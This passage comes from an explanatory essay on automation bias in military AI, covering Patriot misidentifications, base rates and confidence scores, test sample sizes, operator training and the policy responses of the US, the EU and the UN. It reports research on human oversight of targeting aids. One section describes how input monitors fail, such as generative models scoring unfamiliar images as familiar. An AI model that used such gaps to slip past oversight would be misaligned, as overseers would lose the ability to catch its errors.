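Scores can also become badly wrong when the base rate changes, even if every object looks just as it did in training. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites the Defense Science Board's ratio for the first thirty days of the 2003 war, about 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile. Imagine an aid that flags 99% of enemies and 1% of friends. For each enemy missile, it produces 0.99 true alarms on average and 40 false ones. The share of its "hostile" labels that are right is

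0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 40) ≈ 2.4%

For half of its "hostile" labels to be right, the aid could wrongly flag only about one friend in 4,000, whether it used rules or a classifier.

Flights only roughly represent the tracks any one crew saw, and the ratio is a monthly average. During an attack with one missile for every ten friendly aircraft, 91% of the same aid's "hostile" labels would be right. An accurate confidence score for an identical radar picture would therefore have to vary between about 2% and 91%, depending on the situation.

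A classifier doesn't automatically adjust its confidence scores for how rare enemies are. If its developers trained it on equal numbers of friends and enemies, 99% would be the correct score for both its "hostile" and "friend" labels in the training data. It would still show "hostile, 99%" in a sky with 4,000 friends for each enemy, where about 40 of its 41 "hostile" labels would be wrong. The expected calibration error would not reveal this fault, because it pools those 41 labels with thousands of "friend" labels that have the same score. Out of all 4,001 objects, the classifier would label about 3,961 correctly, nearly all of them friends. That is 99%, which matches the scores, so the calibration error would be zero. Developers would have to measure calibration separately for each label to find the fault.

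Anyone who knows the ratio of friends to enemies can easily correct the score. Odds of 99 to 1 when friends and enemies are equally common become 99 to 4,000 when there are 4,000 friends for every enemy, which is 2.4% again. But someone has to estimate the ratio in advance, and an estimate based on the heavy missile attacks the Army expected in 2003 would have left the scores far too high.

The Army has since addressed part of the problem with a written rule. Brookings reports that its manual allows crews to engage aircraft only in manual mode, while they typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles automatically. This protects a friendly aircraft only if the system recognises it as an aircraft, and in 2003 the system labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile.

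### Telling people how reliable an aid is

Even accurate confidence scores help only if people use them. The closest military tests concern a rifle-mounted device that need not involve machine learning. It sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If no reply comes, the target may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises the experiments that Wang, Neyedli, Jamieson and Hollands ran on simulated versions of the device for Canada's defence research agency.

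How much a soldier should rely on such a device depends on how often it fails. Suppose 50 of the 100 people a soldier meets are enemies, and the rest are friends with transponders. If ten transponders are broken, 50 of the 60 people who don't reply are enemies, or 83%. If 25 are broken, the share falls to 67%, and the soldier should want more visual evidence before shooting. The researchers calculated how willing to shoot a participant should be at a given level of reliability, and compared this with what participants did.

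In the first experiment, participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability, and telling them the true figure led to more appropriate trust and reliance. Their decisions therefore improved too, in that their willingness to shoot was closer to the right level. Bryant mentions a gain in telling friends from enemies only for the third experiment, which displayed reliability as a graphic that faded as reliability fell. Combining reliability and identity in one symbol also led to better reliance than showing them separately. The second experiment changed how people activated the aid and how it presented its answer, which affected trust but generally not reliance.

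The researchers knew how reliable the aid was because they had set its reliability. An army has to rely on its own tests to find this out, and the West Point cadets followed the adviser described as well tested more often than the other, although it was no more accurate.

Telling people how accurate an aid is also doesn't always make them rely on it enough. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants doing a difficult task were right 37.0% of the time on their own and only 49.8% of the time when they saw an AI's answers, even though they had learned that its past accuracy was about 76%. If the AI was performing at its usual level, they would have done much better by copying it every time.

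### Showing a score for each case

An operator who knows only an aid's overall reliability can't tell which labels to doubt. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a display that showed an aid's confidence as it changed with conditions. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network to help them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half saw the display, and the others knew only the aid's overall reliability. The pilots with the display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse a first response that wasn't working. Their trust was also better calibrated, as they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

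A larger experiment found no such benefit. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students chose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on each of 200 missions. An aid recommended one of them and was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" (90%) or "somewhat" (60%) confident. When confidence was lower, these students took longer and rejected more of the wrong advice, but also more of the right advice. Overall, they were no more accurate than students who saw no confidence information, and their trust ratings were no different.

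Much of the difference probably comes from what the low scores meant. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* points out that McGuirl and Sarter's aid was right in 89% of cases when its confidence was high and 25% when it was low. A pilot who rejected all low-confidence advice would usually have been right, and some pilots reported doing this. A student who rejected every recommendation marked 60% would have chosen the better vehicle in only 40% of those cases.

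A confidence score can therefore improve decisions directly if it drops far enough to change the best action. Otherwise, it can only help people decide what to check, and they still have to find the error themselves. If a crew fears ignoring a real missile more than firing at something harmless, the best action may not change until the score falls well below 50%, so they may have no reason to act differently at 60% than at 90%.

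The students did become more accurate when the display showed how the aid had worked out its recommendation. It listed which factors, such as rain, the aid had counted for each vehicle, and students could compare these with the map. But they improved by accepting more of the correct advice, and they rejected wrong advice no more often than before.

Better calibration may also fail to change what people do. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, showed people computer-generated rain forecasts and asked how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. A second experiment used predictions about loans. Recalibrating the rain model cut its expected calibration error from 8.9 points to 0.8, but the researchers concluded that calibration alone was not enough. People's decisions followed the forecasts significantly more closely only after a further correction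 for how people read probabilities.

That correction comes from prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of decisions under risk. It holds that people treat very high probabilities as lower than they are, and very low ones as higher. In the formula that Nizri and colleagues used, a person treats a stated probability *p* as

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ ÷ (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.71

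People then act on a displayed 90% as if it were about 79%, and on a displayed 2.4% as if it were about 6.6%. For them to act as if a label had a 90% chance of being right, the screen would have to show about 97%.

The correction changed people's decisions but not their trust, since they rated all versions of the forecast as about equally trustworthy. Following a forecast more closely helps only if the forecast is reliable. An army would also have good reason to hesitate before displaying 97% for labels that are right 90% of the time, because a commander or another piece of software might treat the number as the true accuracy.

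Other civilian studies also found that confidence scores have limited benefits. Nizri and colleagues cite work by Zhang and others in which scores helped to calibrate people's trust but did not by themselves improve joint decisions. Joint decisions also depended on whether the person knew something that could make up for the machine's errors. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to another answer on a quiz-like task. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question raised appropriate switching by 12%. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), feedback meant to help people calibrate their trust did not make their use of the aid more accurate.

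### Confident errors

A high confidence score on a wrong label could make overtrust worse than a plain symbol would. Trust built up by high scores may also last after the scores are gone. *In Automation We Trust* (Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which about 600 people helped train what they believed was a classifier for dog breeds. During training, some saw only images with high confidence scores and others saw only images with low scores. Everyone then reviewed 25 new labels without scores. The high-confidence group changed 11% of the labels and the low-confidence group changed 22%, although the training had no effect on the classifier.

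An operator who trains on clear, easy images could carry misplaced trust into a harder setting in the same way. However, participants who saw the high-confidence images may have thought well of the classifier for reasons other than the scores, because those images were also easier to recognise and more often labelled correctly.

People can also become more confident in their own decisions when the machine is more certain. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. Their average rating was about 0.25 points higher when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low, but only about 0.14 points higher when its advice was right than when it was wrong. Both differences are small. Still, a supervisor who used an operator's confidence as an independent check on a label would partly be counting the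 classifier's score twice.

The form of the advice may matter as much as the confidence score beside it. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* reports an experiment in which nine pilots handled icing without an aid and 18 with one. Accurate information helped, but inaccurate information made pilots perform worse than those with no aid. The harm was particularly large when the display gave commands instead of describing the state of the aircraft. By analogy, a targeting display that shows "engage" could do more harm when it is wrong than one that shows "hostile, 90%".

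Nizri and colleagues cite Vodrahalli and others, who found that people could make more accurate decisions when a display overstated an AI's confidence. Inflated scores would help people who were ignoring good advice by making them follow it. But they would worsen the decisions of a crew that already accepted nearly every label, and developers can't easily know in advance which kind of crew will use the system.

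### Scores under time pressure

In one fast experiment, soldiers paid attention to probability estimates but gained little from them. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, put 36 active-duty soldiers in a virtual street and analysed the results of 29. As a uniformed figure walked towards them, the soldiers had to judge from its camouflage whether it was a friend or an enemy, which took them 3.3 seconds on average. In some rounds, a bar or a row of ten dots above the figure showed a changing estimate of how likely it was to be an enemy. Neither display clearly changed the overall error rate.

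The estimate did change how soldiers judged distant figures. When the camouflage was unmistakable, soldiers were normally more careful about answering "enemy" than "friend". For figures that started far away, 18% of their "enemy" answers were wrong without the estimate, compared with 38% of their "friend" answers. When a row of dots displayed the estimate, the error rates were 33% and 37%, so most of that caution had gone. The study was small, and each percentage is uncertain by more than ten points. The pattern is still worrying, because soldiers seem to have relied on the estimate most when the figure was far away, which is also when it was least accurate.

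Earlier experiments suggest that busy people may need confidence information more than others do. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* contrasts two findings. Bartlett and McCarley found no benefit from showing an aid's certainty as a rating, as odds or as a percentage when participants' only task was judging the colour of dots. Wiczorek and Manzey, whose participants had a second task, found a benefit from alarms with three levels ("ok", "potentially too high" and "too high") over alarms with two. People who have no time to check an aid's advice may rely more on its stated confidence. That would help a busy crew when the scores were accurate but make it more likely to be misled when they were not.

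Three levels may also be easier to use in a hurry than a percentage. But someone has to set the cut-off between "possibly hostile" and "hostile" in advance, and the right cut-off depends on the base rate. Given the base rate in 2003, an accurate display would have marked nearly every flagged aircraft "possibly hostile". The Army expected heavy missile attacks, though, and a cut-off chosen for those would have marked the same aircraft "hostile".

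## Can testing and training restore calibrated trust?

Confidence scores mislead operators when conditions differ from those the developers measured. Testing should reveal when this happens, and training should prepare operators for it. Before 2003, the faults that testers found in Patriot never became part of the crews' training. Defenders of learned classifiers can fairly blame the Army for that. But even a careful army would be limited by what tests can prove and how far training changes behaviour.

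### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a classifier gets all 300 of its test images right. It may still fail sometimes, since a classifier that fails on one image in a thousand would pass the same test about three times out of four. But one that fails on 1% of images would pass only about 5% of the time (0.99^300), and one with a higher failure rate would pass even less often. Testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

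For *n* trials without a failure, they solve (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 to find the highest plausible failure rate *p*. The answer is very close to

*p* = 3 ÷ *n*

Thirty trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is under 10%, and 300 support a claim of under 1%, but a claim of under 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000. One failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

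Air defence aids need some of the larger test samples. For half of an aid's "hostile" labels to have been right in the 2003 war, it could have mislabelled only about one friendly aircraft in 4,000. To show that an aid meets that rate, testers would need to run about 12,000 friendly tracks without one false "hostile" label.

The bound also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 images are frames from three drone flights, and the classifier tends to get a whole flight right or wrong, the test is closer to three trials than to 300. Three trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 63%.

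The trials must also resemble the conditions of use. Suppose that six of the 300 images show snow, and that the classifier fails on 30% of snowy images but never on others. It would still get all six right about 12% of the time. Six clean trials rule out only failure rates above about 39%, so a unit fighting in winter could see a failure rate far above 1% even if the rate across the whole test is "under 1%".

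A fielded system's average accuracy can hide a similar difference. Military Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time overall but less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. Human analysts were correct 84% of the time. The figures are too old to describe the current Maven, but they show why a commander needs accuracy results for each set of conditions.

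### Retraining and repeated tests

A test result applies only to the version of the program that was tested. Retraining can change any of a classifier's outputs, so earlier trials no longer support the same bound on its error rate. Developers who retrain every month need about 1,000 new trials a day to support a bound of 1 in 10,000 for each version.

Developers can save effort by testing the new version on the old test images, provided that none of those images has entered the training data. Each reuse makes the test less reliable. If developers try twenty versions on the same images and keep the one with the best score, part of that score is luck. Simulated images are cheaper and can supply 30,000 trials in an afternoon, but the resulting bound on the failure rate applies to the simulation.

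### Testing written rules

Engineers can test a single written rule with far fewer trials than a classifier needs. If a rule treats anything faster than 300 metres per second as suspicious, they can try tracks just below, at and just above that speed. They don't need to sample thousands of other speeds, because they can see in the code that the rule treats all speeds on the same side of the limit alike. If they change the limit, they can find every rule that uses it and retest only those.

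Combinations of rules are harder to test. Twenty true-or-false conditions give more than a million combinations, and some of the most dangerous ones involve people. In the F-18 shootdown, automatic mode and launcher standby each worked as designed, but the tactical director misjudged how they would combine. To find that kind of fault, testers have to run the whole system with a crew. If those runs are a random sample, the same 3/*n* bound applies as for a classifier.

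Hawley adds that armies often test too late. In American weapons programmes, most serious evaluation comes shortly before a formal review, when development is nearly complete and a redesign would take too much time and money. Hawley calls this sequence an "irreversible waterfall" and says that Patriot and its successors suffered from it. Learned systems might have an advantage here, because developers could retrain a classifier late in a programme more cheaply than they could redesign a radar, but they would then have to repeat the tests.

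### Testing the crew

Testing a machine alone doesn't show how many of its errors operators would catch, and that share is hard to measure when the machine is accurate. If a system is right 99% of the time, a crew that works through 1,000 tracks will see about ten errors. If the crew catches six, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. To estimate the rate to within about ten percentage points, testers would need around 100 errors, which means 10,000 tracks.

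Testers could make the system err more often, but a crew that sees an error every few minutes stays alert, and the complacency that testers want to measure disappears. Bailey and Scerbo dealt with this by giving each participant a single failure in three sessions. An army that did the same would get only one observation per operator and might need 100 operators to test one version of one system. It would also need operators who didn't suspect that the exercise was about automation bias.

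### Stated limits and monitors

Testers can document the conditions in which a system fails. ARI wants Congress to require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract, with a standard "model card" that lists a system's training data, known failure modes and appropriate uses. A card for one of the radar classifiers that Shaya tested could warn users about steep viewing angles. Planners could use the card to decide where not to send the system. But an operator with a minute to decide is unlikely to look it up, and it can't list failures that testing has not found.

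Developers can also enforce some limits in software. A monitor checks each input before the operator relies on the label, as in Shaya's proposal to refer radar images taken from unfamiliar angles to an analyst. That check is a written rule, and a similar one would work equally well with a rule-based system. For changes that are harder to measure, developers can compare the network's internal description of an image, a long list of numbers, with the descriptions of its training images, and flag any image that is too far from all of them.

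Someone has to decide how unfamiliar an image must be before a monitor flags it. Suppose that 1% of images are unfamiliar, and that the monitor flags 90% of these and 5% of the familiar ones. Among 1,000 images, it would raise about nine correct flags and 50 false ones. Operators would soon learn that most flags are false, and they might then ignore the correct ones too.

Monitors meant to flag unfamiliar inputs can also miss them. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) trained models to estimate how probable an image was, given the images in the training set. Models trained on photographs of things like ships, trucks and dogs assigned higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to new photographs of the kind they were trained on. A monitor based on those estimates would not have flagged the house numbers, and an operator who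 trusted it would have had one more reason to accept the classifier's meaningless label.

### Training with failures

Crews who have only seen a system succeed could practise with one that fails. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested this kind of training in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, using a simulated process-control system and 24 participants. An automated aid diagnosed faults and recommended how to manage them. The researchers measured complacency by recording how much of the available information participants looked up before accepting a diagnosis, which is more direct than using a questionnaire. Participants who had met rare failures of the aid during training checked significantly more than those who had not, but they still didn't check everything they should have. The researchers concluded that such training might not be enough to remove complacency.

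The type of failure matters too. In *Experience of automation failures in training* (2016), Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a similar simulation and tested them a week later. During training, the automation worked perfectly for some people, missed faults for others, and gave the wrong diagnosis for the rest. People who had practised with missed faults showed very high automation bias when the system later gave them a wrong diagnosis, so practising with failures did not make them wary of every kind of error. Differences in trust between the groups disappeared during the test session.

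Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is compatible with the 2008 experiment if "prevented" means "eliminated", since participants' complacency fell but did not disappear. The later experiment supports the review more than it contradicts it. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as the civilians did, but the two groups differed in more than their education. An army could reasonably expect training that includes automation failures to help, but it shouldn't count on that training to make every operator check the automation's advice.

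These experiments used scripted failures, and a classifier's failures are harder to build a course around. An exercise based on a Patriot rule that penalises aircraft for leaving a corridor stays accurate until someone changes the rule. For a classifier, instructors would need a collection of its actual mistakes. If version one confuses trucks with tanks in snow, and retraining replaces that fault with one involving buses, operators will have learned to check the wrong vehicles. Some of the habit of checking might carry over, but the 2016 experiment gives reason to doubt it.

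Regular manual practice might avoid part of the problem, because it doesn't require anyone to predict the failures. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy found in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996) that people noticed more automation failures after doing the monitoring task by hand for ten minutes. An image analyst could label vehicles without the classifier for part of each shift. The equivalent is less clear for a crew facing ballistic missiles, which it could never engage by hand.

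Expertise takes longer to build than any of these experiments lasted. Hawley recommends extensive practice on "tough cases" that stretch operators' understanding of the system, and complains that Patriot crews do not stay in their jobs long enough to become proficient. Drills with known answers produce operators who are "brittle" in the same way as the software. Simulators help only partly, because instructors find it hard to recreate the extreme situations in which people most need to intervene. Training is also harder to provide for Maven because more than 100,000 people use it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Most of them probably never approve a strike, so the Pentagon could reserve the longest training for those who do.

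### Planting errors in live work

Airports keep baggage screeners alert with fake threats. Software inserts the image of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, and the screener learns afterwards that it was a test. The tests give screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never receive, and show supervisors how many threats the screeners miss.

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues traced the effect mainly to people becoming less willing to report a target. Several attempts to correct it failed, but short retraining sessions with many targets and full feedback worked, and the benefit lasted into later periods when targets were rare and feedback was absent.

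A targeting unit could plant wrong labels in the same way. Suppose analysts review 1,000 labels a day, ten of which are wrong. A supervisor adds 40 deliberately mislabeled images and removes them before anyone acts on them. If the analysts catch 28 of the 40, they are probably missing about three of the ten real errors. Commanders could not learn this from normal operations, because nobody counts the errors that get through.

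The estimate would be too optimistic if the planted errors were easier to spot than real ones. Labelling a bus as a tank is easy to arrange, but real errors may involve confusing two similar tanks or misidentifying a vehicle half hidden by trees. Planting more errors would also make analysts reject more correct labels if it works by changing how willing they are to report a target. A supervisor who failed to remove a planted target could get people killed. For a crew on live air defence, that risk would probably be unacceptable, and short retraining sessions between shifts are safer.

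Strictly speaking, this method does not calibrate trust. The analysts in the example see errors in nearly 5% of labels from a classifier that is wrong only 1% of the time. If their trust follows what they see, they will trust it less than its accuracy warrants. That may be acceptable, since the purpose is to keep them checking, but training was supposed to bring trust into line with performance.

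### Judging before seeing the label

Software can require operators to commit to an answer before it shows them the machine's. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein (2026), who works on nuclear energy at the Breakthrough Institute, argues for independent judgment in regulatory review. According to the paper, reviewers who routinely see an AI's output first gradually start to review differently and find the change hard to notice in themselves. When the system flags no problem, they may assume there is none, although its training data may just be incomplete. The argument concerns regulators, but the food-substitution experiment in Romeo and Conti's review gives it some support, because people who had to decide first were among those who accepted wrong advice less often.

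Having analysts judge each target before they see the classifier's label takes time. If an independent assessment takes five minutes, a thousand targets take about 83 hours, or ten to eleven analysts each working an eight-hour shift. A headquarters planning strikes on fixed buildings could spare that time. It could instead hide the label for only a random tenth of targets, which would take about eight hours and show how often analysts' independent judgments differ from the classifier's. Neither option suits a Patriot crew with a minute to respond. Judging first also doesn't help with images that the classifier never shows to an analyst.

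Jovchevski and colleagues propose two other kinds of friction. One is a "reflection machine", a program that prompts users to think about their decision and their reasons for it. The other uses "defeaters", epistemology's term for considerations that undermine a belief. For a red "hostile" symbol, a defeater might be a note that a storm has closed the nearest safe corridor and that friendly aircraft are flying around it. Defeaters could help people who never look at the contrary evidence, but would do less for those who see it and still defer to the machine. The ignored warnings in CNN's account of Minab suggest that hurried people can also dismiss a defeater.

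ARI proposes a simpler form of friction, a law giving a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive it, and it would not apply to time-critical defensive systems, which presumably include Patriot in its missile-defence role. Five seconds would prevent an instant confirmation, but the Patriot crew had a minute before the Tornado shootdown, and that was not enough.

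### What governments require

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, sets American policy on autonomous weapons. It requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, retesting after changes, training, and controls that trained operators can readily understand. These measures could reduce automation bias, but the directive sets no limit on that bias and no method for measuring it. Because the directive covers weapon systems, it largely leaves out software such as Maven, which recommends targets for people to approve.

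The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), which the United States launched and dozens of other states endorsed, calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". It also calls for rigorous testing throughout a system's service. The declaration is not legally binding, and its main remedy for automation bias is training, which Parasuraman and Manzey thought could not prevent it.

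European law has a similar weakness. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee them to remain aware of automation bias, which it describes as the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) questions whether requiring awareness is enough. The act also exempts systems used only for military purposes.

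International rules are further away. A United Nations expert group has been drafting elements of an agreement on lethal autonomous weapons since 2024. The group's *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), dated 18 December, records provisional agreement on some wording, but nothing is settled until everything is, so the text places no duty on any state to prevent automation bias. It also describes such weapons as systems that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention, which would exclude a tool that only recommends targets. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (Automated Decision Research, 2026) reports wide support for negotiating on the basis of the group's work.

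The talks produced a weak decision in November 2026. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that a clear majority at a review conference in Geneva initially backed a binding protocol by 2028. Russia rejected the word "negotiate", and after a night of concessions the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of unsettled legal force. Løvold is a critic of the outcome, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes it to American and Russian opposition.

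Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has called for AI adoption at "wartime speed", ARI reports. In May 2025, he cut the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing to 46 people. Even a larger office would need a long time to collect thousands of representative trials for every new version of a classifier.

### The Maven upgrade

The best-known technical response to a recent targeting failure followed the Minab school strike. Keating reports that Palantir upgraded Maven to re-review the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a related idea from targeting experts, in which software would check each target against public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for human review.

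Such a check could work well against old records, because a computer can compare thousands of entries with recent sources without fatigue. It could also make operators rely on Maven more. In an invented example, reviewers catch 30 of 100 outdated records, so 70 get through. If an automatic check removes 80 and the reviewers then stop looking for old records, only 20 get through. Those 20 are the hardest cases, such as a school too new to appear on any public map, and no person is looking for them.

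The upgrade is more an argument for better automation than for calibrated trust. Whether it works depends on how many outdated records it catches and how many sound ones it wrongly flags, and neither Keating nor The Decoder gives those figures. If it raises many false alarms, planners in a hurry may treat them the way CNN's sources say planners treated the earlier warnings.

### Is reliable supervision a reasonable demand?

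Hawley doubts that any of these measures can fully solve the problem. After more than 35 years with Patriot, he wrote that reliable supervision of a complex automated system is in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation". The general who asked for the laboratory's study in 2004 described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. People are very bad at staying alert for that long, and operators must then understand the whole situation at once. Hawley was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for such a job. He wrote that current systems occupy a "dangerous middle ground" because they are not reliable enough to be left alone but are too automated for people to supervise well.

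Unreliable supervision can still be useful, since operators who catch half of a system's errors halve the number that get through. But this only helps commanders who know that operators catch about half. If commanders assume that operators catch every error, they may approve the system for places where too many errors will get through.

Some organisations stay alert for years. Hawley cites air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier decks, where crews maintain what he calls "intelligent wariness". By his account, Patriot units did not meet that standard in 2003 and still did not in 2017. Several of the organisations that did had to develop subcultures that put them at odds with their parent services, so an army can't get the same result just by adding a training course.

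Hawley's objection also applies more strongly to air defence than to target review. A Patriot crew waits hours for something to happen, while a targeting analyst makes one decision after another and has something to examine each time. With enough time for each target, the analyst's job is much closer to ordinary professional work. This reply to Hawley depends on having that time, and Klare cites analysts who warn that people have less and less of it. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports former officials' view that the systems largely did what their programmers intended, while the people behind them may be unable to keep up.

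Commanders control the pace, so they could also slow it after a serious mistake. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, points out that no American rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians. Such a rule would not depend on an operator noticing an error within a minute. It would come too late for the first victims, but it could stop a faulty list or classifier from producing more strikes while investigators looked for the cause.
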